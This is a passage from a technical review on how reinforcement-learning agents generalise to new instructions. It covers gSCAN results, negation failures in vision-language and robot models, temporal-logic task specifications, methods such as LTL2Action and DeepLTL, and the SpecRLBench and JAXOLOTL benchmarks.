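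These results make the failure look less like a basic limit of neural networks, although the evidence was thin. *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (2021) counted only two earlier studies in which agents performed at least 50% better than chance when applying negation to new commands. In all these experiments, "not X" means "something other than X". Temporal logic can express a different requirement, which is to stay away from X while doing something else.

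### A room compared with a flat grid

Hill and colleagues also tested whether the 3D world helped the agent generalise. They built a simpler putting task in both the Unity room and a 9 × 9 grid seen from above. The agent practised lifting ten objects and putting three of them on a bed, and then had to put the other seven there. The researchers trained five agents in each condition, each from different random starting weights.

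| World | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 0.99 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.14 |
| 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |

The difference between the fixed grid and the 3D room was statistically significant. Centring the view on the agent removed most of it, although with so few agents this improvement was barely significant (t = 2.35, against a threshold of 2.31). An agent-centred view normally hides part of the grid, which might have forced the agent to develop a better memory. To rule this out, Hill and colleagues enlarged the view until the whole grid was always visible, and the score stayed at 0.64. They conclude that the benefit comes from the agent always seeing the world from the same position relative to itself.

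A second comparison tested new combinations of colour and shape. The agents had practised commands about red and green objects, and about hats and ice lollies, but never about a red or green hat or ice lolly. Agents in a 3D world scored 0.97 on these combinations and agents in a grid scored 0.91, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). The evidence that 3D worlds help generalisation therefore comes mainly from the putting task.

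More varied views also seem to help. When Hill and colleagues trained a nearly identical network to classify single screenshots from the colour–shape task, it scored 0.80 on new combinations, while an agent that could walk around scored 1.00. The classifier also did slightly worse in training (0.95 against 1.00), but that explains only part of the difference.

The number of practised objects may matter more than any of these features. In the same kind of 3D room, the agent scored over 90% on new putting commands after practising with about twenty objects and 63% after practising with three. The tasks differed in other ways, including the tray, but the pattern agrees with the negation results.

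### gSCAN: the same question with supervised training

Ruis and colleagues designed their benchmark, gSCAN, to test more kinds of recombination. Each example pairs a command, such as "push the small red square", with a small grid containing an agent and several coloured shapes. The network receives a symbolic description of the grid and must output the whole sequence of actions. It learns from more than 300,000 demonstrations, without rewards or trial and error. An answer is correct only if every action matches the reference solution.

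The benchmark has nine test sets, called splits. The table compares the original network with a Transformer that Qiu, Hu and colleagues trained on the same data in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021). They did not test the Transformer on the length split.

| Split | What training left out | Original network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing systematic | 97.7% | 99.95% |
| B | Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0% | 99.9% |
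| C | Red squares as targets | 23.5% | 99.3% |
| D | Targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| E | Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| F | Pushing a square of size 3 | 92.5% | 99.98% |
| G | All but one example of "cautiously" | 0% | 0% |
| H | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 22.2% |
| I | Action sequences longer than 15 steps | 2.1% | – |

Split F is the closest to Hill and colleagues' lifting test. Large squares are heavy and need two pushes to move one cell. In training, the network had pulled such squares and pushed other heavy objects. It combined the two correctly, which agrees with Hill and colleagues' results on verbs and nouns. Split G gives the network one example of "cautiously", so it is not strictly zero-shot. Even with 50 examples, the original network reached only 4.6%.

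Scores on new colour–shape combinations differ widely between the two studies, from 23.5% for red squares in gSCAN to 91% in Hill and colleagues' grid. One likely reason is that gSCAN has only four colours and three shapes, while Hill and colleagues used ten of each. But Qiu and colleagues solved the red-square split without changing the data or adding a 3D world. In their Transformer, the command influences how the network processes the grid, and vice versa. Without this two-way connection, its score on red squares fell from 99.3% to 32.4%. Evidently, either a rich environment or a suitable architecture can help a network recombine what it has learned. The Transformer still needed a great deal of data, and its performance on most splits dropped when Qiu and colleagues used less than about 40% of the training examples.

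The remaining failures occurred because the Transformer could not produce a pattern of actions that was absent from its training data, although it had identified the target. Its agent ended at the right place in 88% of cases on "pull while spinning" and 98% on "cautiously", but it performed the wrong actions along the way. On south-west targets, it usually reached the correct row or column and then failed to make the second turn.

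In *Recursive Decoding*, Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022) fixed much of this by having the network choose one action, update the grid, and process the new grid before choosing the next. This turned a long route into a series of short, familiar decisions. Accuracy on long sequences rose from 2% to 84%. On south-west targets it rose from 0% to 44%, once they also randomised the direction in which the agent initially faced. When any valid route counted as correct, the agent reached 86% of south-west targets on simple walking commands. Some of gSCAN's hardest cases are therefore hard mainly because the original network had to output a complete plan without seeing its effects. A reinforcement-learning policy already observes the result of each action before choosing the next.

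The system in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) scored 80% on "pull while spinning", but only 3% on south-west targets and 0% on "cautiously". It first generates related commands for the same grid, such as pulling the target without spinning, then solves them and uses the solutions as examples. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) reports 100% on splits A to H, using the first 1,000 examples of each. In that system, GPT-3 translated the command into logical facts and a program worked out the actions. People had written the program's rules by hand, so the perfect score does not show that a network can learn them.

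*ReaSCAN* (2021), a successor to gSCAN with more elaborate descriptions of the target, found that a model that did well on most gSCAN splits still failed on new combinations of relations and on longer commands.

The original dispute has not ended either. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a large language model can solve SCAN when given 14 worked examples. In 2023 Lake and Baroni argued in *Nature* that a form of meta-learning meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) replies that the method is very sensitive to its training data, that its networks do not even behave systematically, and that Lake and Baroni never explain why systematic behaviour should be guaranteed. Hill and colleagues' agent would not meet this standard either, since they say that it is not fully systematic and that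 they cannot explain why its generalisation must emerge. But the measured error rate matters more than the missing guarantee to anyone who wants to know whether an agent will obey a new command, and their agent's error rate on verbs and nouns was low.

### Negation in newer systems

Models still do not handle negation reliably, despite increases in model size and far more training data. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) used 79,000 examples to test models that match images with text, and the models often performed at chance. *NegVQA* (2025) found significant weaknesses in 20 vision-language models, with performance falling and then rising as model size increased. According to *Bi-MCQ* (2026), the problem persists even after training on captions that contain negation.

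Difficulty with negation also occurs in text alone. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares how language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer ordinary questions and negated versions of them. The models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases.

The closest modern counterparts to Hill and colleagues' agent are vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, added a negated mention of an irrelevant object to simple commands. The success rate of a fine-tuned version of π0, one such model, fell from 47.6% on the original tasks to 22.2%. The gripper came close to the correct object in 71.9% of attempts, down from 99.0%, so part of the drop occurred before the robot tried to grasp anything.

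In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed tasks in which the negation is essential. Their benchmark, NegaBench, pairs ordinary commands with negated ones, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate", in the same simulated scenes. They fine-tuned three policies on ordinary commands only.

| Policy | Ordinary commands | Negated commands |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.09% | 1.05% |
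| π0 | 68.20% | 15.40% |
| π0.5 | 92.77% | 2.60% |

On a physical robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 91.6% of trials with ordinary commands and 12.4% with negated ones. Clumsiness cannot explain such a large difference. If the permitted foods are a hamburger and fries, a robot that picked at random among those and the chips would avoid the chips two times in three. A score of 2.60% suggests that π0.5 acted on the noun and disregarded the "except", as Hill and colleagues' agent had done after six negated words, but much more consistently. The test is also harder than theirs because fine-tuning included no negated commands, so any ability to handle "not" had to come from earlier training.

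Li and colleagues raised π0.5's score to 88.45% by adding small trainable layers. They needed no new robot demonstrations, but they trained the layers on the negated commands the policy later had to follow, so this is not a zero-shot result. They also tried having a separate vision-language model rewrite each command in positive form before passing it to an unmodified π0.5. This required no robot training on negation and raised success on negated commands to 55.70%, but the rewriting introduced errors into ordinary commands, where success fell from 92.77% to 71.58%.

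## Policies that follow temporal-logic formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing sequences of events. Fixed rules define every symbol in it, including "not", whereas Hill and colleagues' agent had to learn what "not" means from examples and learned the wrong meaning when it had few. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and reinforcement-learning researchers later adopted it to specify tasks.

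*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives practical reasons for preferring formulas to English. To train an agent on English commands, someone has to write many commands for each environment and a reward function for each one. A formula needs no separate reward function, because a program can check whether a sequence of events satisfies it. Formulas also follow a simple grammar, so a program can generate as many as training requires. One of the paper's two task sets has more than 5 × 10³⁹ possible tasks.

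A person still has to state the task in LTL. Programs can translate many English instructions into formulas, but a policy given a mistranslated formula will carry out the wrong task.

### The parts of a formula

The smallest parts of a formula are atomic propositions, which are statements about the current state that are either true or false. Consider a household robot with muddy wheels and three propositions:

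- a: the robot is on the carpet
- b: the robot is at the sink
- c: the robot is at the cupboard

A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it, called an assignment. If the robot is at the sink and nowhere else in state s, then L(s) = {b}. An episode produces a sequence of assignments, and a formula is either true or false of the whole sequence.

Formulas combine propositions with ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and ¬ ("not"), and with operators that refer to time:

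- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- G p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

F(b ∧ F c) sends the robot to the sink and then to the cupboard, F b ∧ F c allows it to visit them in either order, and G ¬a keeps it off the carpet for ever. A longer formula combines a sequence with a temporary prohibition:

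¬a U (b ∧ F c)

The formula reads "not a until b, and eventually c". The robot must keep off the carpet until it reaches the sink, and from then on it must get to the cupboard at some point. It may cross the carpet on the way from the sink to the cupboard, though the English instruction "keep off the carpet until you've been to the sink, then go to the cupboard" leaves some doubt about this. A visit to the cupboard before the sink is allowed but doesn't count. A robot that stays where it is forever fails, because "until" requires the sink visit to happen.

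### Rewriting the formula as events occur

In the doorway, the robot should head for the sink if it has not been there yet and for the cupboard if it has. Its camera image may be the same in both cases, so a policy that receives only the image and the original formula needs a memory. Formula progression, which Vaezipoor and colleagues took from research on planning, removes this need by rewriting the formula after every step so that only the unfinished part of the task remains.

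Write prog(σ, φ) for the result of rewriting formula φ after observing the assignment σ. A proposition becomes "true" if it belongs to σ and "false" if it does not. For "not", "and" and "or", the procedure rewrites each part separately. The rule for "until" is

prog(σ, p U q) = prog(σ, q) ∨ (prog(σ, p) ∧ (p U q))

The formula "p until q" holds if q is true now, or if p is true now and the whole formula holds from the next step. F c is shorthand for "true until c", so it becomes "true" when the robot is at the cupboard and otherwise stays the same.

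When the robot reaches the sink, σ = {b}. Then b becomes "true", F c stays F c, and ¬a becomes "true", which gives

F c ∨ (¬a U (b ∧ F c))

The second alternative also requires a visit to the cupboard, so the formula simplifies to F c. LTL2Action uses a program called Spot to simplify formulas in this way. The table covers every assignment the robot could observe at the start.

| Propositions that are true | What the formula becomes |
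|---|---|
| None, or only c | No change |
| a, with or without c, but not b | False |
| b, with or without a, but not c | F c |
| b and c, with or without a | True |

The formula in the third row specifies exactly when the carpet is forbidden. If the sink stood on the carpet and a and b became true at the same step, the robot would still satisfy the formula, because "until" forbids the carpet only at the steps before the robot reaches the sink.

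The agent's reward is 1 when the formula becomes true, −1 when it becomes false, and 0 at every other step. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy that uses only the current state and formula gets as much reward as the best policy that uses the full history.

### The automaton and its subgoals

Progression produces only four different formulas in this task, and they can serve as the states of an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as assignments arrive:

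- In "Start", the whole formula remains. If b comes true, the automaton moves to "Halfway", or straight to "Done" if c is true as well. If a comes true without b, it moves to "Failed".
- In "Halfway", F c remains. If c comes true, the automaton moves to "Done".
- "Done" and "Failed" are permanent.

Any other assignment leaves the automaton where it is.

A path from "Start" to "Done" is a plan for completing the task. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, turn such a path into a sequence of reach-avoid subgoals. For each step along the path, the reach set A⁺ contains the assignments that move the automaton to the next state on the path. The avoid set A⁻ contains those that would move it to any other state. If the carpet, sink and cupboard do not overlap, only one proposition can be true at a time, and the path through "Halfway" gives

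(reach b, avoid a), (reach c, avoid nothing)

A search through the automaton finds every such path. The formula F b ∨ F c has two, because the robot can finish at either the sink or the cupboard.

### What the policy should maximise

The usual objective resembles the one that Sohn and colleagues used for subtask graphs, but counts each episode simply as a success or a failure:

maximise E[ 1(τ ⊨ φ) ], with φ drawn from ξ and τ produced by the policy when given φ

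Here ξ is a distribution over formulas, τ is a trajectory, and 1(τ ⊨ φ) equals 1 if τ satisfies the formula φ and 0 otherwise. The expectation is therefore the probability that a trajectory satisfies a formula drawn from ξ.

This objective ignores speed, so reaching the cupboard after ten thousand steps counts as much as reaching it after ten. Jackermeier and Abate therefore discount every step, which can change the best policy. For example, with γ = 0.99, a 10-step route that succeeds 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.86, while a 30-step route that always succeeds scores 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, so training favours the riskier short route. They accept this trade-off because they consider efficiency important in practice. An alternative called eventual discounting ignores the steps between successes. It guarantees a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible success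 probability, but it gives the agent no incentive to finish quickly.

### Tasks without an end

Some tasks never finish. The formula G F b ∧ G F c requires the robot to keep returning to both the sink and the cupboard for ever. Progression cannot reward this task because G F b turns back into G F b after each visit to the sink, so the formula never becomes "true", however many rounds the robot completes. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, conclude that rewarding such tasks requires information that progression alone does not track.

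A temporal-logic formula can be translated into a Büchi automaton, in which some states are accepting. A sequence of events satisfies the formula if the automaton can visit an accepting state infinitely often. For the patrol task, the automaton stays in one state until the robot visits b and in another until it visits c. Once the robot has visited both, the automaton passes through an accepting state and the cycle restarts. The agent earns a reward on every pass, which encourages it to keep patrolling. The same rule covers tasks that end. In the carpet example, "Done" is an accepting state that the automaton never leaves and therefore visits infinitely often. Because no test can last for ever, experimenters count the visits to accepting states within a fixed number of steps.

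The formula F G b requires the robot to eventually reach the sink and then stay there forever. However long it has stayed, it could still leave. The limit-deterministic Büchi automata used in this research handle such tasks by giving the policy an extra action, a jump that changes the automaton's state without moving the robot. Taking this action commits the policy to staying, and the attempt fails if the robot later leaves the sink.

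### LTL2Action: the whole formula as input

Two studies from 2020 tried different ways of giving formulas to a policy. According to Vaezipoor and colleagues, Kuo and colleagues connected recurrent networks to match the formula's structure, and the policy had to remember what had already happened. León and colleagues allowed only one temporal operator, "eventually". Their reasoning module picked a proposition that would advance the task, and the policy only had to make that proposition true. Most later methods build on one of these approaches, giving the policy either the whole task or one piece at a time.

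LTL2Action gives the policy the whole formula, but uses progression instead of memory. It represents the formula as a syntax tree. For ¬a U (b ∧ F c), the root U has ¬ as its left child and ∧ as its right child. Below ¬ is a, below ∧ are b and F, and below F is c. A graph neural network starts with a vector for each symbol and repeatedly updates each node's vector using those of its children. It has separate weights for left children, right children and the single child of an operator such as ¬. The policy receives the root's final vector, which represents the task, along with the observation. When the robot reaches the sink, making b true, progression reduces the tree to F with c beneath it.

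Information moves up one level per round, so information about c takes three rounds to reach the root. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), which compares all six methods described here, points out that there must be enough rounds for the deepest formula the policy will face. With too few, the policy would have no information about the lowest parts of the tree.

Each training episode starts with a new random formula. The network may be able to handle unseen formulas because they contain the same symbols and it processes each kind of branch with the same weights wherever that branch occurs. The rules of LTL determine when a formula is satisfied, but they are not built into the network. It has to learn from rewards what the operators mean, for example that ¬*a* U *b* requires avoiding *a* until *b* is true.

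Vaezipoor and colleagues make this easier with a pretraining exercise that has no physical world. Each action makes one proposition true, and the agent has to turn a random formula into "true" in as few actions as possible. For the carpet task, it should make b true and then c. The network learns something about how formulas work before it has to steer a robot, and the same training can be reused for any environment with the same formulas.

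### GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL: one step at a time

In 2023, Wenjie Qiu and colleagues introduced GCRL-LTL, in which a separate program works out what to do next, so the policy does not need to interpret temporal operators such as "until". As *JAXOLOTL* describes it, the policy trains only to reach single propositions, such as "go to b", and never receives a formula. A second network then learns to estimate how well the agent could reach one proposition from the states it passes through on the way to another.

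At test time, the system builds the automaton and chooses the path through it whose estimated values have the highest product, which it finds by minimising the sum of their negative logarithms. For example, it chooses a path with values of 0.9 and 0.8 (product 0.72) over one with 0.99 and 0.6 (product 0.59), even though the second path has a higher first value. The policy receives only the first proposition on the chosen path.

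The policy does not learn avoidance during training, so GCRL-LTL adds a rule at test time. If the robot seems close to reaching the carpet, the system blocks the action that the policy would choose to get there. This requires discrete actions, so continuous movements have to be discretised. The safeguard is also weak, because it blocks only one action and a similar one might still take the robot onto the carpet.

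GenZ-LTL, introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), trains a policy on single reach-avoid subgoals such as (reach b, avoid a). During an episode, the agent receives a new random subgoal each time it completes one, until it violates a subgoal or runs out of time. It therefore practises starting a subgoal from where it finished the previous one, as it must in a longer task.

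Guo and colleagues treat avoidance as a hard constraint, because if the robot touches the carpet before reaching the sink, nothing it does later can satisfy the formula. A penalty of −1 would still let the policy trade safety for speed, as in the example of the two routes. GenZ-LTL instead learns a separate estimate of the worst violation the policy will commit from each state. Training aims to keep this estimate at or below zero wherever a safe route exists and to maximise the return within that limit. Where no safe route exists, it aims to make the violation as small as possible. The learned policy satisfies the hard constraint only approximately, and in a simulated world of coloured zones it still violated some of the test formulas in 1% or 2% of attempts.

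The second part of GenZ-LTL changes what the policy observes. Suppose the robot has a distance sensor for each colour of zone. For a given subgoal, all that matters is which zones to reach and which to avoid. The system therefore gives the policy the readings for the colour to reach. It merges the readings for all the colours to avoid, keeping the distance to the nearest one in each direction. The policy then gets the same observation for "reach blue, avoid green" and "reach red, avoid yellow" if the zones to reach and the zones to avoid are in the same places.

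This reduction requires separate observations for each proposition, all from the same kind of sensor, and someone has to design the merging rule. A single camera image does not provide this separation. Where the reduction does not apply, the policy receives the full observation and a code for the subgoal.

GenZ-LTL also accounts for subgoals that turn out to be impossible. If a subgoal takes much longer than any did at the end of training, the system tries another route through the automaton. With F b ∨ F c, a robot that cannot get to the sink can go to the cupboard instead. If no alternative remains, the system reports failure. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been possible at the start, because an earlier choice could have ruled out the only solution.

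### DeepLTL and StructLTL: the steps ahead

DeepLTL gives the policy the whole remaining sequence of subgoals, so it can take the cupboard into account on the way to the sink. At the start of each training episode, the agent receives a random sequence. It earns 1 for completing it and −1 for making any assignment in the current avoid set true. Training begins with single subgoals that have nothing to avoid, and moves on to longer sequences with avoidance as the agent improves. Formulas and automata are used only at test time.

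One network encodes each subgoal's reach set and avoid set, and the order of their members doesn't affect the encoding. A recurrent network then processes the sequence from the last subgoal to the current one, so that the current subgoal most directly influences the action. For endless tasks, the sequence repeats the automaton's loop a fixed number of times.

At test time, the system lists the sequences that would satisfy the formula from the automaton's current state. The learned value function estimates the return for each sequence, and the policy follows the one with the highest estimate. The system chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. Since training penalised violations, the estimates reflect the risk of a violation. For example, if either the sink or the cupboard would satisfy the formula, but the sink is surrounded by carpet that the agent must avoid, the cupboard should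 get the higher value.

If places can overlap, the avoid set as defined can include assignments that would help complete the task. Suppose the robot can be at the sink and the cupboard at the same time. On the path through "Halfway", the assignment {b, c} would complete the task at once, but it belongs in the avoid set because it moves the automaton to a state other than the next one on the path. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every departure from the path could be too restrictive. In practice, DeepLTL keeps an assignment in the avoid set only if it would substantially lower the expected return.

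Overlap also makes the sets longer. With three propositions there are up to 2³ = 8 assignments, and with ten there are up to 1,024. DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each assignment, so nothing in its design relates {a, b} to {b}. StructLTL, which Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, replaces each set with the shortest equivalent Boolean formula, one that uses only "and", "or" and "not". In the carpet task with overlapping places, two assignments lead from "Start" to "Halfway", {b} and {a, b}. Together they become

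b ∧ ¬c

The network learns one vector for each proposition and a transformation that represents "not". It combines these into "and" clauses, then joins the clauses with "or". What it learns about a proposition in one formula can therefore help with other formulas that contain it. An attention mechanism then adjusts the representation of the current subgoal according to the later ones, generally giving more weight to nearer subgoals.

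Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) tried Boolean formulas in an earlier workshop paper with the same title, using a chess-like world where many propositions can be true at once. They searched a prepared list of formula patterns because finding the shortest formula is intractable in general. StructLTL instead uses a standard algorithm from digital circuit design.

### SemLTL: labels on the automaton's states

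Listing every path becomes slow for large automata. Abate and colleagues avoid this in SemLTL by giving the policy a description of the automaton's current state. In most automata built from formulas, the states are just numbered, so "state 3" in one is unrelated to "state 3" in another. SemLTL uses a newer kind of translation that labels each state with the formulas that remain to be satisfied. When only F c remains in two different tasks, their states therefore have the same label, and the policy receives the same description for both.

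For an endless task such as G F b, the remaining formula never changes, so the label includes a second formula to track the current round. The second formula starts as F b and becomes "true" when the robot reaches the sink. This marks the round as complete, and the formula resets to F b.

The policy receives numbers calculated from these labels. One of them, trueness, estimates how easy a formula is to satisfy. It is the fraction of true-or-false combinations that make the formula true when each outermost time-based part is treated as a variable. The formula F b ∧ F G c has two such parts, and only one of their four combinations makes the formula true, so its trueness is 0.25. Once the robot has visited the sink, which satisfies F b, only F G c remains, and trueness rises to 0.5. SemLTL gives the policy the change in trueness that each possible assignment would cause.

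Under this definition, ¬a U (b ∧ F c) has a trueness of 0.5, because the whole formula is a single "until". Stepping on the carpet lowers it to 0. Reaching the sink raises it to 0.75 if progression leaves the formula as F c ∨ (¬a U (b ∧ F c)), since three of the four truth assignments to its two parts make it true. But if the formula is first simplified to F c, trueness stays at 0.5 despite this progress. The measure therefore depends on how a formula is written. It can also be above 0 for a formula that is impossible to satisfy. Abate and colleagues note that F b ∧ G ¬b has a trueness of 0.25.

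Trueness covers only the immediate effect of an event, so the policy also receives a second set of numbers describing which propositions will matter afterwards. In the carpet task, these numbers indicate that c will be essential after b. The policy trains on random formulas of increasing difficulty and receives a reward for each visit to an accepting state.

SemLTL builds each state of the automaton only when an episode reaches it. In one family of grid-world tasks, the complete automata had 1,072 states on average, and SemLTL built about seven of them per episode. DeepLTL, which needs the complete automaton, could not produce a single action for these tasks within ten minutes.

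### How much is new at test time?

In all six methods, a new formula can reach the policy as something familiar. Suppose a world has zones of four colours that never overlap. A subgoal that names one colour to reach and any selection of the other three to avoid can take only

4 × 2³ = 32

forms. There are infinitely many formulas about these colours, but a policy can practise all 32 subgoals during training. With twelve letters instead of four colours, the number rises to 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576, which is still tiny compared with the number of possible formulas. The table shows what remains new to each policy.

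| Method | What the policy receives | What it practises in training | What can be new to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Syntax tree of the remaining formula | Random formulas | The tree |
| GCRL-LTL | One proposition | Every proposition | Nothing in the input |
| DeepLTL | Sequence of reach-avoid subgoals | Random sequences up to a set length | The combination or length of the sequence |
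| GenZ-LTL | One reach-avoid subgoal | Random subgoals | Little or nothing in the input |
| StructLTL | Sequence of Boolean formulas | Random sequences up to a set length | The Boolean formulas, or the combination or length of the sequence |
| SemLTL | Numbers describing the remaining formula | Random formulas | The combination of numbers |

GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL carry out tasks they have never received before, but most of the generalisation comes from a hand-written program. The program translates the formula into an automaton and breaks it into steps, and the trained policy carries out steps of a kind it has practised. This resembles Andreas and colleagues' policy sketches, except that a program writes the sketch. The approach is useful in practice, but its success is weak evidence that a neural network can understand new specifications. A high score mainly shows that the policy reliably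 achieves its subgoals, including from unfamiliar starting points.

The same caution applies less strongly to methods that give the policy more of the task. Guo and colleagues suggest that DeepLTL did well on some unseen formulas because its training had probably included the same sequences of subgoals. DeepLTL did worse on formulas that required longer sequences.

LTL2Action's main test draws new formulas from the same distribution as the training formulas. With 5 × 10³⁹ possible formulas, almost any draw is new, but it usually resembles many formulas from training. Vaezipoor and colleagues therefore also tested larger tasks, with formulas of up to 210 symbols, up from 75 in training. The average total reward, out of a maximum of 1, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when the number of avoidance sequences to complete in parallel rose from at most two to three. The average total reward stayed at 0.98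 when the sequences instead became twice as deep.

The StructLTL experiments controlled the novelty more carefully. In one test, training included conditions with at most two parts joined by "and", such as "in region A and carrying a crate", while the test tasks needed three, so the policy received conditions of a kind it had not practised. StructLTL completed between 77% and 97% of attempts on each of the six tasks, while DeepLTL completed 4% to 12% on three of them. In another test, training sequences had at most two steps and test sequences had up to twelve. The success rate fell as the sequences grew but remained high.

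The propositions are almost always the same in training and testing. *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about earlier work, including LTL2Action, and studies tasks whose propositions change. In its example, a robot arm moves a tower of eight blocks from one place to another, and each block has its own starting and finishing height. The system learns how the policy's weights should change from one block to the next. After training on the first four blocks, it generated policies that moved the other four. This is extrapolation along an ordered scale and depends on the tasks following a regular pattern, so it would not help with an unrelated new proposition such as "the robot is at the fridge". Vaezipoor and colleagues had some preliminary success with new propositions by describing each one by its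 features instead of giving it an arbitrary code.

### What the methods take for granted

All six methods assume that the designers have chosen the propositions in advance and supplied an accurate labelling function. In the experiments, this function reads the simulator's internal state, so it detects exactly when the robot is on the carpet. This makes the problem easier than in Oh and colleagues' Minecraft world, where the agent had to detect for itself when it had finished an instruction. Here, the labelling function detects the event, and the automaton or the formula updates automatically. The policy still has to learn grounding, since it must connect b with the sink in its observations to get there.

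StructLTL requires a list of the assignments that can occur in the environment to find the shortest Boolean formulas. GenZ-LTL's reduced observations require separable sensor readings. LTL2Action and SemLTL train on formulas from a chosen distribution, and may do badly on formulas very unlike those seen in training. DeepLTL and StructLTL do not need a distribution of formulas, but someone still has to choose the length and complexity of the training sequences.

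A real robot would have to infer the labels from its sensors, and one mistake could send the automaton into the wrong state. If the robot wrongly registers a visit to the sink, the formula becomes F c, and the robot may cross the carpet with muddy wheels even if every later step of the system works correctly. *JAXOLOTL* lists learned or uncertain labelling functions as an open problem, and reports that Pannacci and colleagues have begun to address it by training the policy together with a network that recognises the propositions.

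## Benchmarks for temporal-logic policies

A method's score can vary greatly between studies. Abate and colleagues tested DeepLTL and SemLTL on short tasks in LetterWorld, a grid of letters that the agent has to visit or avoid, and both succeeded in 98% of attempts. When Jackermeier and colleagues tested them in LetterWorld for the JAXOLOTL benchmark, DeepLTL scored 87% and SemLTL 79%. The tasks, the training and the code had all changed, so it is hard to say which change made the two methods' scores differ.

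Most earlier comparisons had this problem, because each team used its own environments, programs and task lists. Training was also slow. With the original code, ten runs of DeepLTL take 14 hours on a desktop computer, and many studies used only a few runs per method.

### Two attempts at a fair comparison

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık et al., April 2026) varies the environments as well as the formulas. It has 19 variants of three environments: LetterWorld; ZoneEnv, a plane with coloured zones; and a robot arm that reaches into coloured regions. The robot in ZoneEnv can be a simple point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged "ant". It can sense the zones through distance readings or a camera, and the zones can move. Success rates fell when the robot was harder to control, used camera images or had a restricted view, and when the zones moved.

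SpecRLBench ran each method with its original code, but gave all of them the same policy network and 15 million training steps. Other differences between the programs could still affect the results. JAXOLOTL, released by Jackermeier and colleagues in September 2026, removed most of these differences by rewriting all six methods from the previous section in one program with shared components. The program converts automata and formula trees into fixed-size tables before training, so everything can run on a GPU. Ten runs of DeepLTL then take 8 minutes. In ZoneEnv, the rewritten methods match the originals' success rates to within 1.1%.

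| JAXOLOTL environment | What the agent does | Propositions |
|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | Moves around a 7 × 7 grid | 12 letters |
| ZoneEnv | Drives a point robot among coloured zones | 4 colours |
| FrankaZoneEnv | Moves a robot arm's gripper through coloured spheres | 8 colours |
| Warehouse | Drives around, and picks up and drops vases and crates | 3 regions and 2 kinds of carried object |

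Warehouse is the only environment where several propositions can be true at once, for example when the robot carries a crate through region A. Each environment has ten formulas for tasks that end and ten for endless tasks. ZoneEnv and Warehouse have ten more that require the agent to reach a condition and then maintain it.

Both teams tested some of their own methods. SpecRLBench comes from the group that developed GenZ-LTL, and the JAXOLOTL team includes researchers who developed DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL. GenZ-LTL came first on ordinary finite tasks in both benchmarks wherever its reduced observations were available, so that result does not depend on which group ran the test.

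### Scoring finite and endless tasks

Both benchmarks score tasks that end mainly by success rate. SpecRLBench also separates attempts that broke a prohibition from those that ran out of time. Its average number of steps covers only successful attempts, which can make a weak method look better than it is. On the simpler LetterWorld formulas, LTL2Action took the fewest steps, 6.5 on average, but it succeeded in only 59% of attempts and may have finished mostly the easy ones. GenZ-LTL took 6.8 steps and succeeded in 98%. Guo and colleagues treat the step count as a secondary measure for this reason.

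For endless tasks, both benchmarks count visits to accepting states. In a patrol task, each visit is one completed round. In a task such as "reach the sink and stay there", every step the agent stays can count as a visit, so totals run into the hundreds and cannot be compared with patrol scores.

The two benchmarks treat violations differently. JAXOLOTL averages the count over all episodes, while SpecRLBench leaves out any episode in which the agent broke a prohibition and reports the violation rate separately. On SpecRLBench's patrol tasks in ZoneEnv, DeepLTL averaged 44.6 visits and GenZ-LTL 54.9, which looks like a modest difference. But DeepLTL broke a prohibition in 34% of episodes and GenZ-LTL in 4%. If those episodes counted as zero, the averages would be

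0.66 × 44.6 ≈ 29 and 0.96 × 54.9 ≈ 53

### Why the policy is the statistical unit

Jackermeier and colleagues train each method ten times from different random starting points, which produces ten policies. Each policy attempts every formula 512 times. They average a policy's results over episodes and then over formulas, so each policy contributes a single number z. The 95% confidence interval for the method is

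z̄ ± 2.26 × s / √10

where z̄ is the mean of the ten numbers and s is their standard deviation. The factor 2.26 comes from Student's t distribution for ten values.

With ten formulas, the policies also have 100 individual policy–formula scores. Treating these as independent measurements would give a much narrower but misleading interval, because one policy's scores tend to be correlated. For example, a policy that never learned to find blue zones will fail every formula that requires one.

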